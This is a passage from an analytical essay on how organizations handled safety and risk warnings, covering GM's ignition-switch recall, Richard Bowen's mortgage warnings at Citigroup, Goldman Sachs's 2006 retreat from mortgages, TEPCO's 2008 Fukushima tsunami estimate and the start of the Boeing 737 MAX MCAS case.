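On January 31, 2008, GM held a training session for engineers that included slides on how to write about faults. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the regulator's settlement with GM, reproduces the slides. One lists words and phrases to avoid, including lurid ones such as "rolling sarcophagus" and the name "Challenger," but also "dangerous," "defect," "failure," "problem," "safety" and "serious." Another slide gives replacements, such as "has potential safety implications" for "safety" and "does not perform to design" for "defect."

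In the slides, GM also criticized comments from employees who drove company cars. Over ten weeks, 34 percent of the safety comments contained language GM considered inappropriate, mainly opinions. GM gave "Dangerous ... almost caused accident" as one example of an unhelpful comment. Its example of a helpful one described windshield wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes.

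The guidance was reasonable in part, because an engineer can do more with the comment about the wipers than with the word "scary." It also told staff to make sure that product risks were "addressed and closed out," and another part of the training gave "not recognizing buds of problems" as a recurring reason for recalls. But the slides also told staff to imagine their words in a newspaper, and showed them documents that had hurt other carmakers.

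A good warning should state both the observation and its consequence. Someone who follows the guidance can write that the key moved to accessory when a knee touched it, but the reader then has to work out that the driver could die. Readers at GM had repeatedly failed to do so. All three words of the Impala driver's phrase "serious safety problem" are on the list. The slides came too late to explain why engineers had misclassified the stalls in 2004 and 2005, but they made the mistake harder to correct.

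Fear may have had a similar effect. Steven Oakley, a GM employee, told Valukas's team he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. The consent order required GM to enforce its policy against retaliation and to disavow the advice on wording in its training.

### The lawsuit and the recall

Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her family sued GM. In 2013, an engineering expert working for the family's lawyer took apart an older and a newer ignition switch and found that they differed inside, despite having the same part number. GM had investigated the airbags for years without making this comparison, and it took another ten months after the expert's finding to recall the car.

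On February 7, 2014, GM notified NHTSA of a safety defect in 619,122 Cobalts and Pontiac G5s. It added 748,024 Ions and other cars on February 25, and another 823,788 cars on March 28 because mechanics might have put the old switch into newer cars during repairs. The total was 2,190,934 cars in the United States and about 2.6 million worldwide.

In the consent order of May 2014, GM admitted that it had not notified NHTSA within five working days and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. By then it had linked 13 deaths to the switch. GM's compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017).

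In September 2015, GM also settled a criminal case with federal prosecutors in New York for $900 million. It admitted that from the spring of 2012 until February 2014 it had failed to tell NHTSA and the public about the defect. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charges later if GM kept to the terms, and they did not charge any employees.

### Was there a cover-up?

Valukas found a long series of individual and organizational failures, but no deliberate cover-up. He told the House committee under oath that his team had found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld information about the Cobalt that they considered safety information. By that test, an engineer who thought a stall was only an inconvenience could keep quiet about hundreds of stalls without covering anything up. The finding is also consistent with Valukas's account that DeGiorgio concealed a change to the switch.

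Valukas had wide access to GM's files and staff. But GM's board had hired him, his law firm already worked for the company, and the lawyers for the crash victims did not answer his invitations to talk. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat at the hearing, said the report did not fully explain why GM had not initially considered stalling to be a safety issue.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the report a whitewash. Its best evidence, presented in a letter to Valukas, is that a senior GM committee approved a safety recall of some model-year 2002 Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys on May 26, 2004, because an electrical spike could make them stall (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). NHTSA had been investigating those cars since January 2003, and all 76 owners in its survey had called stalling a safety hazard. A federal court had also ruled against GM in 1976 over a fault that stopped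 the engine. Gay Kent, who was head of product investigations, filed the 2004 recall report and also appears repeatedly in Valukas's account of the ignition switch.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GM as a whole did not know a stall could be dangerous, since at least some senior people knew in 2004. But it does not show that the Cobalt engineers also knew, or that anyone looked at their reports and decided to hide a danger. The letter's evidence also does not establish its claim that Valukas designed the report to avoid a criminal prosecution, because an investigator can leave out a relevant recall for other reasons.

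Misunderstanding may explain the decisions in 2004 and 2005, when the engineers didn't know the switch could disable the airbags, but it is a poor explanation for the silence after the spring of 2012, given what GM later admitted to prosecutors. The admission doesn't identify which employees chose to say nothing.

### Checks that would have caught the mistake

The simplest check would have been to list every system that stops working when the key moves to the accessory position and ask the engineer in charge of each one what happens next. The committee that met in March 2005 included engineers from different systems for roughly this purpose. If the engineer who knew the airbags had answered that question, nobody could have kept calling the fault a nuisance.

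GM could also have compared the label with its own earlier decisions. Anyone who wanted to class the Cobalt's stalls as an inconvenience in 2005 would then have had to explain in writing how they differed from the stalls behind the 2004 recall. There might have been a good explanation, but working it out would at least have brought the two groups of people together.

A label should also expire on a set date or be reviewed after a specified event. Each report of a death or an uninflated airbag in a Cobalt should have prompted someone to review the old "annoyance" entries for that car. The investigator has to search by what happened, such as "engine stopped" or "airbag did not inflate," because the component code may be wrong. When accident rates change between model years, the investigator should also disassemble parts from before and after the change, as the Melton family's expert did, and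 not rely on the part numbers.

Stalls have many harmless causes, and Barra noted that a driver can stall a car by running out of gas. A carmaker cannot open a full investigation into every complaint, so the check on a complaint's label has to be simple enough to use on all of them. When a complaint did raise a safety question, the consent order barred GM from delaying a recall meeting to look for the precise cause or a remedy. For a year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue under consideration in cars already on the road, including issues its investigators had not yet settled.

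## Getting an answer from senior managers: Citigroup and Goldman Sachs

Unlike most of the people who saw General Motors' ignition fault, Citigroup mortgage executive Richard Bowen recognized a danger in June 2006. He spent the next seventeen months warning his superiors that the bank was buying and reselling tens of billions of dollars a year in home loans that did not meet its own standards. They responded with an investigation and a working group, but the bank kept buying the loans.

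Bowen was an underwriter, someone who checks whether a loan meets a lender's rules. In early 2006, Citigroup made him chief underwriter for the mortgages it bought from other lenders. He supervised more than 220 underwriters and was responsible for over $90 billion of loans a year. The fullest account of his warnings is his *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010), a 28-page statement for the official inquiry into the crisis. He wrote it more than two years after the events and without recent access to the bank's files, so it is weaker evidence than his weekly reports would be. But he attached the most important document, an e-mail he sent in November 2007.

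### What "defective" meant

Each year, Citigroup bought about $50 billion of prime mortgages, meaning loans to people with good credit, through a channel it called delegated flow. More than 1,600 mortgage companies sold loans this way. Citigroup's underwriters did not look at the files before the bank bought the loans. The seller promised that it had followed Citigroup's rules, and after the purchase a quality team under Bowen checked a small sample. The bank's policy set a minimum agreement rate of 95 percent between the team's decisions and the sellers' decisions on the sampled loans. Until June 2006, the figures that went to the committee in charge generally met that standard.

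Bowen found that the 95 percent combined two verdicts, "agree" and "agree contingent." The second meant that the underwriter would agree with the seller only if missing documents turned up and confirmed what the seller had written. For example, a file might put a borrower's debts at 45 percent of income without any proof of the income. When the team separated the verdicts, only 40 percent of the files had a plain "agree."

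| Verdict on the file | Share of files, mid-2006 | Loans at least 30 days late, bought and sold from January 2006 to October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40% | 5.7% |
| Agree contingent (papers missing) | 55% | 9.4% |
| Disagree | 5% | 13.4% |

Bowen counted the second and third groups as defective, for a defect rate of about 60 percent. In 2007 he put it at more than 80 percent. Citigroup resold most of these loans, mainly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, and promised that the files met Citigroup's rules. A buyer who found a defective file could make Citigroup buy back the loan. Bowen was therefore warning that Citigroup could be forced to buy back many loans, at its shareholders' expense.

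In 2006, missing papers accounted for eleven of every twelve defective files. Many managers told Bowen that this was only a "technical exception" and that such loans would perform as well as any others. He suspected that some sellers left out exactly the papers that would have led the bank to reject the loan. In June 2006 he asked for automated records that could settle the argument, and he got them in November 2007. Loans with missing papers were about 1.6 times as likely to be late as loans with complete files, so the managers were wrong. But fewer than 10 percent of the loans with missing papers were a month or more late, so a defect rate of 80 percent did not mean that most of the borrowers would default. If the bank kept to its usual pace, it bought roughly another $70 billion of loans through the channel while the two sides waited for the records.

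At least one of Bowen's figures was less solid. He reported that 70 percent of a sample of government-insured mortgages were defective, and inferred the same rate for the 96 percent of such loans that nobody had sampled. By his own description, the quality team sampled only borrowers with credit scores below 550, whose files were probably worse than average. A manager could therefore fairly have questioned the inference, though not the defects the team found in the files it read.

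Bowen had a separate complaint about subprime loans, which the bank bought in large pools. Its policy allowed it to buy a pool only if underwriters approved at least 90 percent of a sample. In the third quarter of 2006, he wrote, the chief risk officer for that business began changing refusals into approvals. In one pool of more than $300 million from the investment bank Merrill Lynch, underwriters refused 716 loans and the risk officer approved 260 of them. Citigroup bought another Merrill pool, worth $320 million, with an approval rate of 72 percent. Press reports sometimes confused the two complaints. CBS News' *Citigroup Exec Warned Chairman of Mortgage Risk*, for example, attributed the 60 percent rate to a subprime subsidiary, although Bowen had found it among prime loans.

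### Warnings that stopped short of the auditors

Bowen raised his concerns in weekly reports, e-mails and meetings. His manager, Owen Davis, was also alarmed and sent his own warnings. In one from mid-2006, Davis predicted "serious long-term consequences for failing to take action." Bowen's concerns got a better reception than most warnings do. At his request, the unit responsible for internal controls investigated in 2006 and concluded that the delegated flow channel had been breaking the bank's risk policies since at least 2005.

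Citigroup's internal auditors worked outside the lending division and could have pressed it to act, but by Bowen's account the division kept most of this from them. In October 2006 he had a subordinate enter two risks in the bank's risk-tracking system, the shortage of quality staff and the lack of automated tools. She gave both the highest ratings for severity and risk level because the auditors reviewed every risk rated that high. In December, the internal controls unit told her to lower the ratings. For both risks, the severity went from "Business Issue" to "Workpaper" and the risk level from "Important" to "Medium." The risks stayed in the system, but the auditors no longer had to review them.

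In March 2007 the auditors happened to find a subprime loan that Citigroup had bought from Merrill Lynch even though the underwriters had refused it, and they asked for an explanation. Bowen sent a senior risk officer documents showing that it was one of 260 such loans in the same pool. In the formal reply, the people who answered the auditors defended buying that one loan, citing the bank's large relationship with Merrill, and did not mention the other 259, which they knew about.

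### The e-mail of November 3, 2007

In late October 2007, newspapers reported that Citigroup faced further losses and that its board would hold an emergency meeting on Sunday, November 4. On Saturday, November 3, Bowen wrote to four people outside his division: Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee; the senior risk officer; the chief financial officer; and the chief auditor. The American Prospect gives the subject line as "URGENT -- READ IMMEDIATELY -- FINANCIAL ISSUES."

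He warned of "breakdowns of internal controls" and of large losses that the bank might not have recognized. He gave his defect rates and asked for an investigation by officers from outside the consumer lending group. He had been "agonizing for some time" over the issues, according to American Banker's *Citigroup Executive Warned of Subprime Risks*. He escalated the problem well, because he wrote to people with the authority to act, told them what was wrong and asked for something specific. By writing to the chief auditor, he also got around the managers who had kept his findings from her staff. However, he wrote on a weekend when all four recipients had many other reasons to worry.

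A Citigroup lawyer called Bowen on the Tuesday and said that the bank was taking the e-mail seriously and would call him when it needed him. Bowen wrote to the lawyer again in November and December, asking to talk, but nobody contacted him about the e-mail until January 7, 2008. Over the next month he spent more than five hours on conference calls with the company's lawyers. On February 6 the bank gave his remaining underwriting duties to other managers and put him on "Special Projects," with three staff. The following week it placed him on paid leave.

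Bowen later concluded that the executives may not have wanted the details before the end of the year, when they had to certify the bank's internal controls. The dates are consistent with that explanation, but also with a legal department overwhelmed by the bank's other problems. The dates alone don't prove retaliation either, because Citigroup had already moved some of his duties to other managers in a series of reorganizations. Bowen filed a retaliation complaint in April 2008. According to *Was This Whistle-Blower Muzzled?* (Cohan, 2013), he settled it as part of a separation agreement that paid him less than $1 million. He left the bank in January 2009.

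### What Citigroup said it had done

When Bowen testified in 2010, a Citigroup spokeswoman told American Banker that the bank had promptly and carefully reviewed his concerns and taken corrective action. That June, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress had created to examine the causes of the crisis, asked Rubin for a timeline showing "precisely" how the bank had responded and who had been involved. Rubin answered that the e-mail had gone to "the appropriate personnel" and that Citigroup should be able to describe the rest. In September, the Commission asked the bank the same question.

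The bank's lawyers replied on November 1 that Citigroup had immediately begun an investigation in mid-2006 and had dismissed the head of the group that did the underwriting review. A working group that included Bowen had drawn up a plan, and the bank had revised its policies and added staff and technology. Before Bowen wrote to Rubin, the bank had also closed the business that bought pools of subprime loans. It reviewed the issues again after his e-mail.

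Much of this agrees with Bowen's account, which also describes an investigation and a working group, so he did get an answer in 2006. But the lawyers did not mention the defect rate or its rise to 80 percent, gave few dates, and named nobody except Bowen. They also said the measures for prime loans improved a review done before purchase, whereas Bowen wrote that his team checked delegated flow loans only after the bank had bought them. If he was right, better checking would have lowered the defect rate only if the bank then stopped buying from the worst sellers. According to his testimony, the working group noted that the bank was not taking the enforcement steps its policy required against such sellers, and purchases grew through 2007. Closing the subprime business was a stronger measure, but it came about a year after he first objected, when the subprime market was already collapsing, so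 his warnings may have had little to do with it.

### The shortened testimony

The Commission's staff interviewed Bowen for four hours in February 2010 and invited him to testify in public on April 7. He sent them 28 pages of written testimony on March 30. His lawyer told him that Bradley Bondi, the Commission's deputy general counsel, wanted substantial changes and about ten fewer pages, and that Bondi feared Citigroup would "declare war" on both Bowen and the Commission. According to Cohan, Bowen says the staff wanted him to remove the names of Citigroup employees, his doubts about the bank's certification of its controls, and what had happened to him after he wrote to Rubin. He cut eight pages. At the hearing, when a commissioner asked what had happened, the chairman, Phil Angelides, interrupted.

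Citigroup's outside lawyer denied putting pressure on the Commission, and Bondi denied that anyone had suppressed relevant information. In a reply also titled *Was This Whistle-Blower Muzzled?*, Angelides (2013) pointed out that the Commission had published the e-mail to Rubin with Bowen's testimony and featured his allegations in its final report. The Commission also sent those allegations and the February interview to the Justice Department. The department called Bowen once and never called back, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

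Despite their difference in tone, these accounts agree that Bowen's warning stayed on the public record. The requested cuts mainly concerned who had received the warning, what they did about it, and what happened to him afterward. Someone who watched the hearing could learn that a Citigroup executive had warned his superiors, but much less about how they treated him, which is harder to find out. It is unclear whether Citigroup caused the cuts. The main evidence is what Bowen's lawyer told him about the lawyer's conversations with the staff, and the lawyer may have misjudged the staff's motives. The National Archives later released the original 28 pages.

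### The $13 billion and the $55 billion

Bowen's warnings concerned the quality of mortgages that Citigroup bought from other lenders. The losses that most damaged the bank came from a different part of its business, which built collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) out of mortgage securities. Investors in a CDO are paid in a fixed order. Holders of the "super-senior" slice are paid first, so they lose money only after all the other investors have lost their entire investment. Citigroup kept many of these slices. It had also issued "liquidity puts," promises to buy back debt backed by super-senior slices if other investors stopped buying it.

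On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told the public that its securities business had $13 billion in subprime exposure. A presentation to the board's audit and risk committee dated the same day showed $55 billion, made up of (in rounded figures) the $13 billion, $16 billion of super-senior slices, and $27 billion of liquidity puts and similar promises. The bank announced the additional $43 billion or so on November 4. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked Rubin and Charles Prince, the former chief executive, to explain the gap and the delay.

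Rubin replied that he had not been on the committee and did not recall reviewing the presentation. Prince wrote that the bank had considered the super-senior positions different from subprime exposure, because experts inside and outside the company believed they were extremely unlikely to lose value. The bank's stress tests support his account of what staff believed. Two of the three tests applied past price movements to the holdings, and before September 2007 both showed zero losses because super-senior slices had never fallen in value during the period they covered. Cheng, Raina and Xiong's evidence about managers' own houses also suggests that few people in the business expected a crash.

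A sincere belief that the slices were safe explains why the bank put them under a separate heading, but not why shareholders had to wait until November for a figure that a board committee could read in October. By then subprime securities had been losing value for months, and investors might reasonably have wanted to judge the slices' safety for themselves.

Bowen's e-mail probably did not prompt the announcement of the $43 billion a day later, because that figure was already in the committee's papers in October and he had not written about CDOs. The repurchases he predicted did happen, but they involved much smaller sums. In his testimony, he cited a $493 million charge that Citigroup took in its 2009 accounts for promises about loans it had sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mostly in 2006 and 2007. Citigroup's North American business lost $29 billion in 2008 from all causes.

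InvestmentNews' *Why does the SEC protect banks' dirty secrets?* claims that when the government rescued Citigroup, it guaranteed "the very same" mortgages that Bowen had warned about. Some of them may have been in the guaranteed pool, but Citigroup had sold about four-fifths of the delegated flow loans. Even if the executives had acted on all of his warnings in 2006, the bank would still have held the super-senior slices.

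### Goldman Sachs in December 2006

In December 2006, the mortgage desk at Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, lost money day after day. The losses were small for a firm of its size, but in the middle of the month David Viniar, its chief financial officer, called traders and risk managers together, and they decided to reduce the firm's exposure to mortgages. Goldman reported a record profit for 2007, although it too took government money in the panic of autumn 2008.

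Goldman revalued its positions every day, so a fall in mortgage prices showed up at once in a number that senior managers already watched. Viniar could therefore point to a run of losses that had reached him without anybody having to argue for it. Citigroup's super-senior slices could not have produced such a signal, because until mid-2007 the bank generally carried them at their original cost. It did so because the newest comparable deals were still selling at similar prices. The bank had already sold most of the loans in the defective files Bowen found, so those did not show up in daily profits either, and he had to persuade people with words and sample results.

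The decision protected Goldman but did little for anyone else. The firm did not announce it, and outsiders can follow the discussion only because a Senate subcommittee later obtained and published the firm's e-mails. During 2007, Goldman kept selling mortgage securities to clients while it cut its own holdings and bet that the market would fall. In July 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission complaint about one of these securities. Goldman's marketing material had not told buyers that a hedge fund betting against the security had helped choose its contents. The settlement was about the hedge fund's role and did not establish that Goldman should have shared its own view of the market.

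Goldman argued that its clients were professional investors who could judge the risks, and that a firm that makes markets cannot explain its own position to every customer. This argument has some merit, because buyers of CDOs knew that a bank on the other side might disagree with them. But a firm that wants to reduce its exposure has to find somebody else to take it on, and a public warning would lower the price before the firm could sell. A bank that heeds a warning about its own holdings therefore has a reason to keep the warning quiet. Bowen's stated aim was also to protect his own bank, Citigroup, and its shareholders, although he recorded that some colleagues wondered whether the bank was failing to report the defects to investors as required.

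### How the supervisors explained the difference

Two banks are too few to show why some firms respond better than others. In late 2007, seven supervisory agencies from the United States and four European countries compared eleven large banks and securities firms that had fared very differently. The agencies sent them a questionnaire and met their senior managers in November. As the Senior Supervisors Group, they published the results in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

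The supervisors found that some firms recognized the growing risks and reduced them, others recognized the risks and accepted them, and the rest did not fully recognize them in time. Some of the more successful firms had identified the main sources of risk as early as mid-2006, about when Bowen began to write. That gave them up to a year to sell or insure their holdings while the cost was still reasonable. Their chief executives, risk officers and business heads discussed what each was seeing and then made one plan for the whole firm. At firms that did worse, business heads made some of these decisions in isolation, sometimes increasing the firm's exposure.

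The more successful firms also did more to check their own numbers. They doubted the credit ratings of complex securities and had staff who could value the underlying loans. Once the market turned, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out its price. They looked at several measures of the same risk, including daily profit and loss. The firms with the largest problems tended to rely on outside ratings and continued to price super-senior slices at or near their original value while the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

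The supervisors did not name the firms, so Goldman's and Citigroup's places in the comparison are unknown. But what Citigroup told the Commission resembles the description of the weaker group. Prince did not believe that the bank had used its own tools to judge the mortgage securities inside its CDOs, and the bank built its own model for pricing super-senior slices only after new CDO deals dried up in 2007.

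The supervisors compared firms with different results, which avoided some of the selection on the outcome that weakens most inquiries. But they knew how each firm had fared when they asked its managers to explain what happened, and a manager whose firm has done well will probably remember its discussions as frank. The Senior Supervisors Group acknowledged in its covering letter that it had reviewed only eleven firms, that its judgments rested mainly on conversations with them, and that it had finished before the turmoil was over. Lehman Brothers failed six months after that letter. The supervisors also looked at how information moved through each firm in general, and did not count warnings from staff or check how managers had answered them.

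### Does a stronger risk department help?

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a draft that the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli circulated in 2010, covers more firms with a narrower measure. Ellul and Yerramilli gathered information by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) organized risk management. From facts such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives, they built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk department was. Companies that scored high in 2006 held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities when the crisis began.

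The 2013 *Journal of Finance* version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* found that companies with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning less exposure to rare but very large losses. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, companies with higher scores also had lower tail risk later.

This is better evidence than a pair of famous cases, but it does not prove that a strong risk department makes a bank safer. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, and its bank would then have done well even with a weak risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem in their draft by adjusting for permanent differences between companies, such as a long tradition of caution. They also allowed for the influence of past risk on how a bank sets up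 its controls. They could not rule out that a change of attitude or a new chief executive altered both a bank's controls and its risk-taking at about the same time.

The index also measures how a bank organizes its risk department, which is weak evidence of whether anyone listens to warnings. In Bowen's account, Citigroup had plenty of risk officers, but one of them changed 260 refusals into approvals, and the most senior risk officer was among the four people who received Bowen's e-mail.

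## Acting on a warning that is costly and uncertain: Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX

Richard Bowen could support his warning about Citigroup's mortgages with loan files. Staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had no comparable evidence in 2008, when they calculated that a tsunami could swamp the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Their calculation assumed an earthquake in a place where no such earthquake had ever been recorded. TEPCO asked outside engineers to study the question, but it still had not revised its official estimate on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami knocked out power at the plant and three reactors melted down.

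### Where the 2008 estimate came from

Engineers estimate a tsunami's height by assuming an earthquake of a certain size and location, calculating how it would move the seabed, and simulating the water's path to the shore. They call the assumed earthquake a wave source. The disagreement about Fukushima was mostly over which wave sources to include.

In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. TEPCO used it to estimate a tsunami height of up to 5.7 meters at Fukushima, and responded by raising pumps and making buildings watertight, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), a timeline the company issued after the accident. The method included no wave source in the deep trench off Fukushima because nobody knew of a tsunami that had started there.

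That July, a government body called the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a forecast that treated the trench as one long zone, from the Sanriku coast in the north to the Boso Peninsula near Tokyo, and held that a large tsunami could start anywhere in it, including off Fukushima. The two approaches drew opposite conclusions from the lack of any recorded large tsunami starting off Fukushima. The trench there might be unable to produce one, or might produce one so rarely that none had occurred since records began.

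In the spring of 2008, TEPCO ran a trial calculation based on the government's forecast, using the wave source of a tsunami that struck the Sanriku coast in 1896. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports the resulting height as up to 15.6 meters. It attributes that figure to the forecast itself, but TEPCO's timeline shows that the company did the calculation.

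| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Tsunami from Chile, used for the original permits | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.4–5.7 m |
| Spring 2008 (trial) | A tsunami like that of 1896, starting off Fukushima | up to 15.6 m |
| By 2009 (trial) | The Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | up to 9.2 m |
| February 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 m |
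| March 11, 2011 | The actual tsunami | up to about 15 m |

The 2008 trial came very close to the tsunami's actual height, but partly by luck, because TEPCO had based it on a smaller earthquake from 1896. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes the 2011 earthquake as a magnitude 9.0 rupture of a large fault at the trench. The trial was still right that the sea could rise far above the plant's defenses, which is what mattered for protecting it.

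### Who saw it, and when

In June 2008, TEPCO staff presented the results to Sakae Muto, then deputy general manager of the nuclear division. They told him that a tsunami of more than 10 meters could hit the plant, according to the Japan Disasters Archive's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. The calculation had been only a signal until they presented it to him as a danger to the plant, which made it an internal warning. In October, TEPCO responded by asking the Society of Civil Engineers to review its tsunami modeling. Ichiro Takekuro, an executive vice president and one of the most senior people to receive the warning, saw the results only after that request.

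The following February, TEPCO raised its official estimate from 5.7 to 6.1 meters and took the countermeasures it considered necessary. It acted on this 40-centimeter increase within months of seeing a result almost 10 meters higher. The lower estimate came from a method that everyone accepted. TEPCO seems to have decided what to act on by how settled the evidence was, giving little weight to how bad the outcome would be.

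TEPCO's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), already knew part of the problem. In June 2009, a government tsunami expert complained to a regulatory panel that TEPCO had not dealt with the Jogan tsunami at all. The panel advised TEPCO to consider simulations of it, which reached 9.2 meters, and TEPCO discussed the subject with NISA that summer. But NISA learned of the estimate above 10 meters only from a document dated March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster, according to Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*.

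In its papers for that meeting, TEPCO described countermeasures as "under consideration" and promised to revise the official tsunami height "at an appropriate time," with a target of October 2012 (Japan Disasters Archive's *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*). The meeting lasted 30 or 40 minutes. NISA took no immediate action, though by then action could hardly have helped. "There is absolutely nothing you can do in four days," Hideyuki Hirakawa, who studies how governments use science, said in The Hindu.

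The warning became public in August 2011, when a NISA official told reporters about the March document. TEPCO confirmed the next day that Muto had seen the figures in 2008.

### Was it reasonable to wait?

A TEPCO spokesman said the trial was a voluntary exercise that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models," according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. He also denied reports that NISA had told the company to prepare for a larger tsunami. TEPCO had sensibly sent the technical dispute to the body that wrote the accepted method. The company also faced a more certain danger from earthquakes. One had struck Niigata Prefecture, on the other coast, in July 2007, and TEPCO was rechecking its plants against both earthquakes and tsunamis.

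Some of the research TEPCO did while it waited was useful. In 2009 and 2010 it looked for sand and mud left by the Jogan tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, which was useful but limited evidence about how far the tsunami had reached. A company that rebuilt its defenses after every alarming trial calculation would spend a lot of money on dangers that turned out not to exist.

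The case against waiting for the study to finish is that TEPCO could have limited flood damage without building a huge sea wall or settling where the next earthquake would start. Shareholders who later sued its executives pointed to cheaper measures, such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground. TEPCO also knew it could limit damage by making buildings watertight, as it had done in 2002.

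The study was also unlikely to settle that question soon. The Society had worked on estimating the probability of tsunamis from 2003 to 2005, and was still working on it in 2008. Four more years of research could narrow the range of plausible answers, but could not replace centuries of missing records. TEPCO is not known to have set a point at which it would protect the plant if the uncertainty remained. Under those conditions, study turns into delay even if everyone involved is working honestly and hard, because every inconclusive result becomes a reason to continue.

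The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) repeats an earlier inquiry's criticism that Japanese nuclear policy let power companies use compliance with government standards as an excuse. This fits TEPCO's behavior fairly well, because as long as the accepted method gave an estimate of 6.1 meters, the company could comply with it and still have an unanswered warning on file.

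Waiting to build a sea wall was defensible in 2008, but waiting to protect the backup power was much harder to defend, because the possible harm was enormous and a partial remedy was available. It is less clear whether that remedy would have prevented the meltdowns, since it would have had to survive a 15-meter wave and then supply power to equipment that had also survived.

### What the courts decided

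More than 40 TEPCO shareholders sued former executives in 2012, after the company's own audit board had not done so. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ruled that four of them could have averted the disaster with proper care, and ordered them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, about $90 billion. *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, attributes about 1.6 trillion yen of this to decommissioning the plant and 4.6 trillion to decontamination and other measures. Most of the remainder was compensation for victims.

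On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami and that the long-term forecast was not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The defendants had argued that the risk was unpredictable and the studies were not credible (Taipei Times, 2025).

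Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the ruling "logically flawed." He said that nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis even now, so by the court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable for neglecting them (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court found the government not liable to victims in four group lawsuits. In the only criminal case over the Fukushima accident, an appeal court upheld the acquittal of former TEPCO executives. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* contrasts this result with the shareholders' 2022 win. Both outcomes could stand because a criminal conviction needs stronger proof than a civil award.

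The two civil rulings differ on how reliable a forecast must be before directors have to act on it. A strict standard makes sense if the only remedy is to shut down a power plant, but less sense if the remedy is a spare generator. A single test of foreseeability can miss that difference. Yoichiro Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. One possible answer is that the directors made a misjudgment but should not owe 13 trillion yen for it.

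The average loss from waiting depends heavily on the probability of disaster. Suppose, hypothetically, that TEPCO could have fully protected the plant's backup power for 50 billion yen, and that a tsunami capable of causing a meltdown had a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking each year. The chance of one striking during a four-year study would be about 0.4 percent. Multiplying that by the 13.3 trillion yen the District Court awarded gives an average loss of 53 billion yen, which is more than the protection would have cost.

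If the annual probability is 1 in 10,000, waiting costs about 5 billion yen on average. Waiting is then cheaper if the study has more than about a one-in-nine chance of showing that the protection is unnecessary. Both probabilities describe very unlikely events, and a director could have called either event unforeseeable.

### Boeing's software and its single sensor

Boeing's problem was cheaper to investigate than TEPCO's, because engineers can test how pilots react in a simulator. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled near a stall, when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to deal with this. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilot by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

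The plane had a sensor on each side of the fuselage to measure the angle at which the plane met the air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilot pulled the nose back up and the reading stayed wrong, MCAS pushed it down again. A version of the software on a Boeing military tanker used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

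On October 29, 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, a false reading triggered it four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts the events using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it judges Boeing harshly, but it quotes many of the original messages.

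### The questions engineers asked

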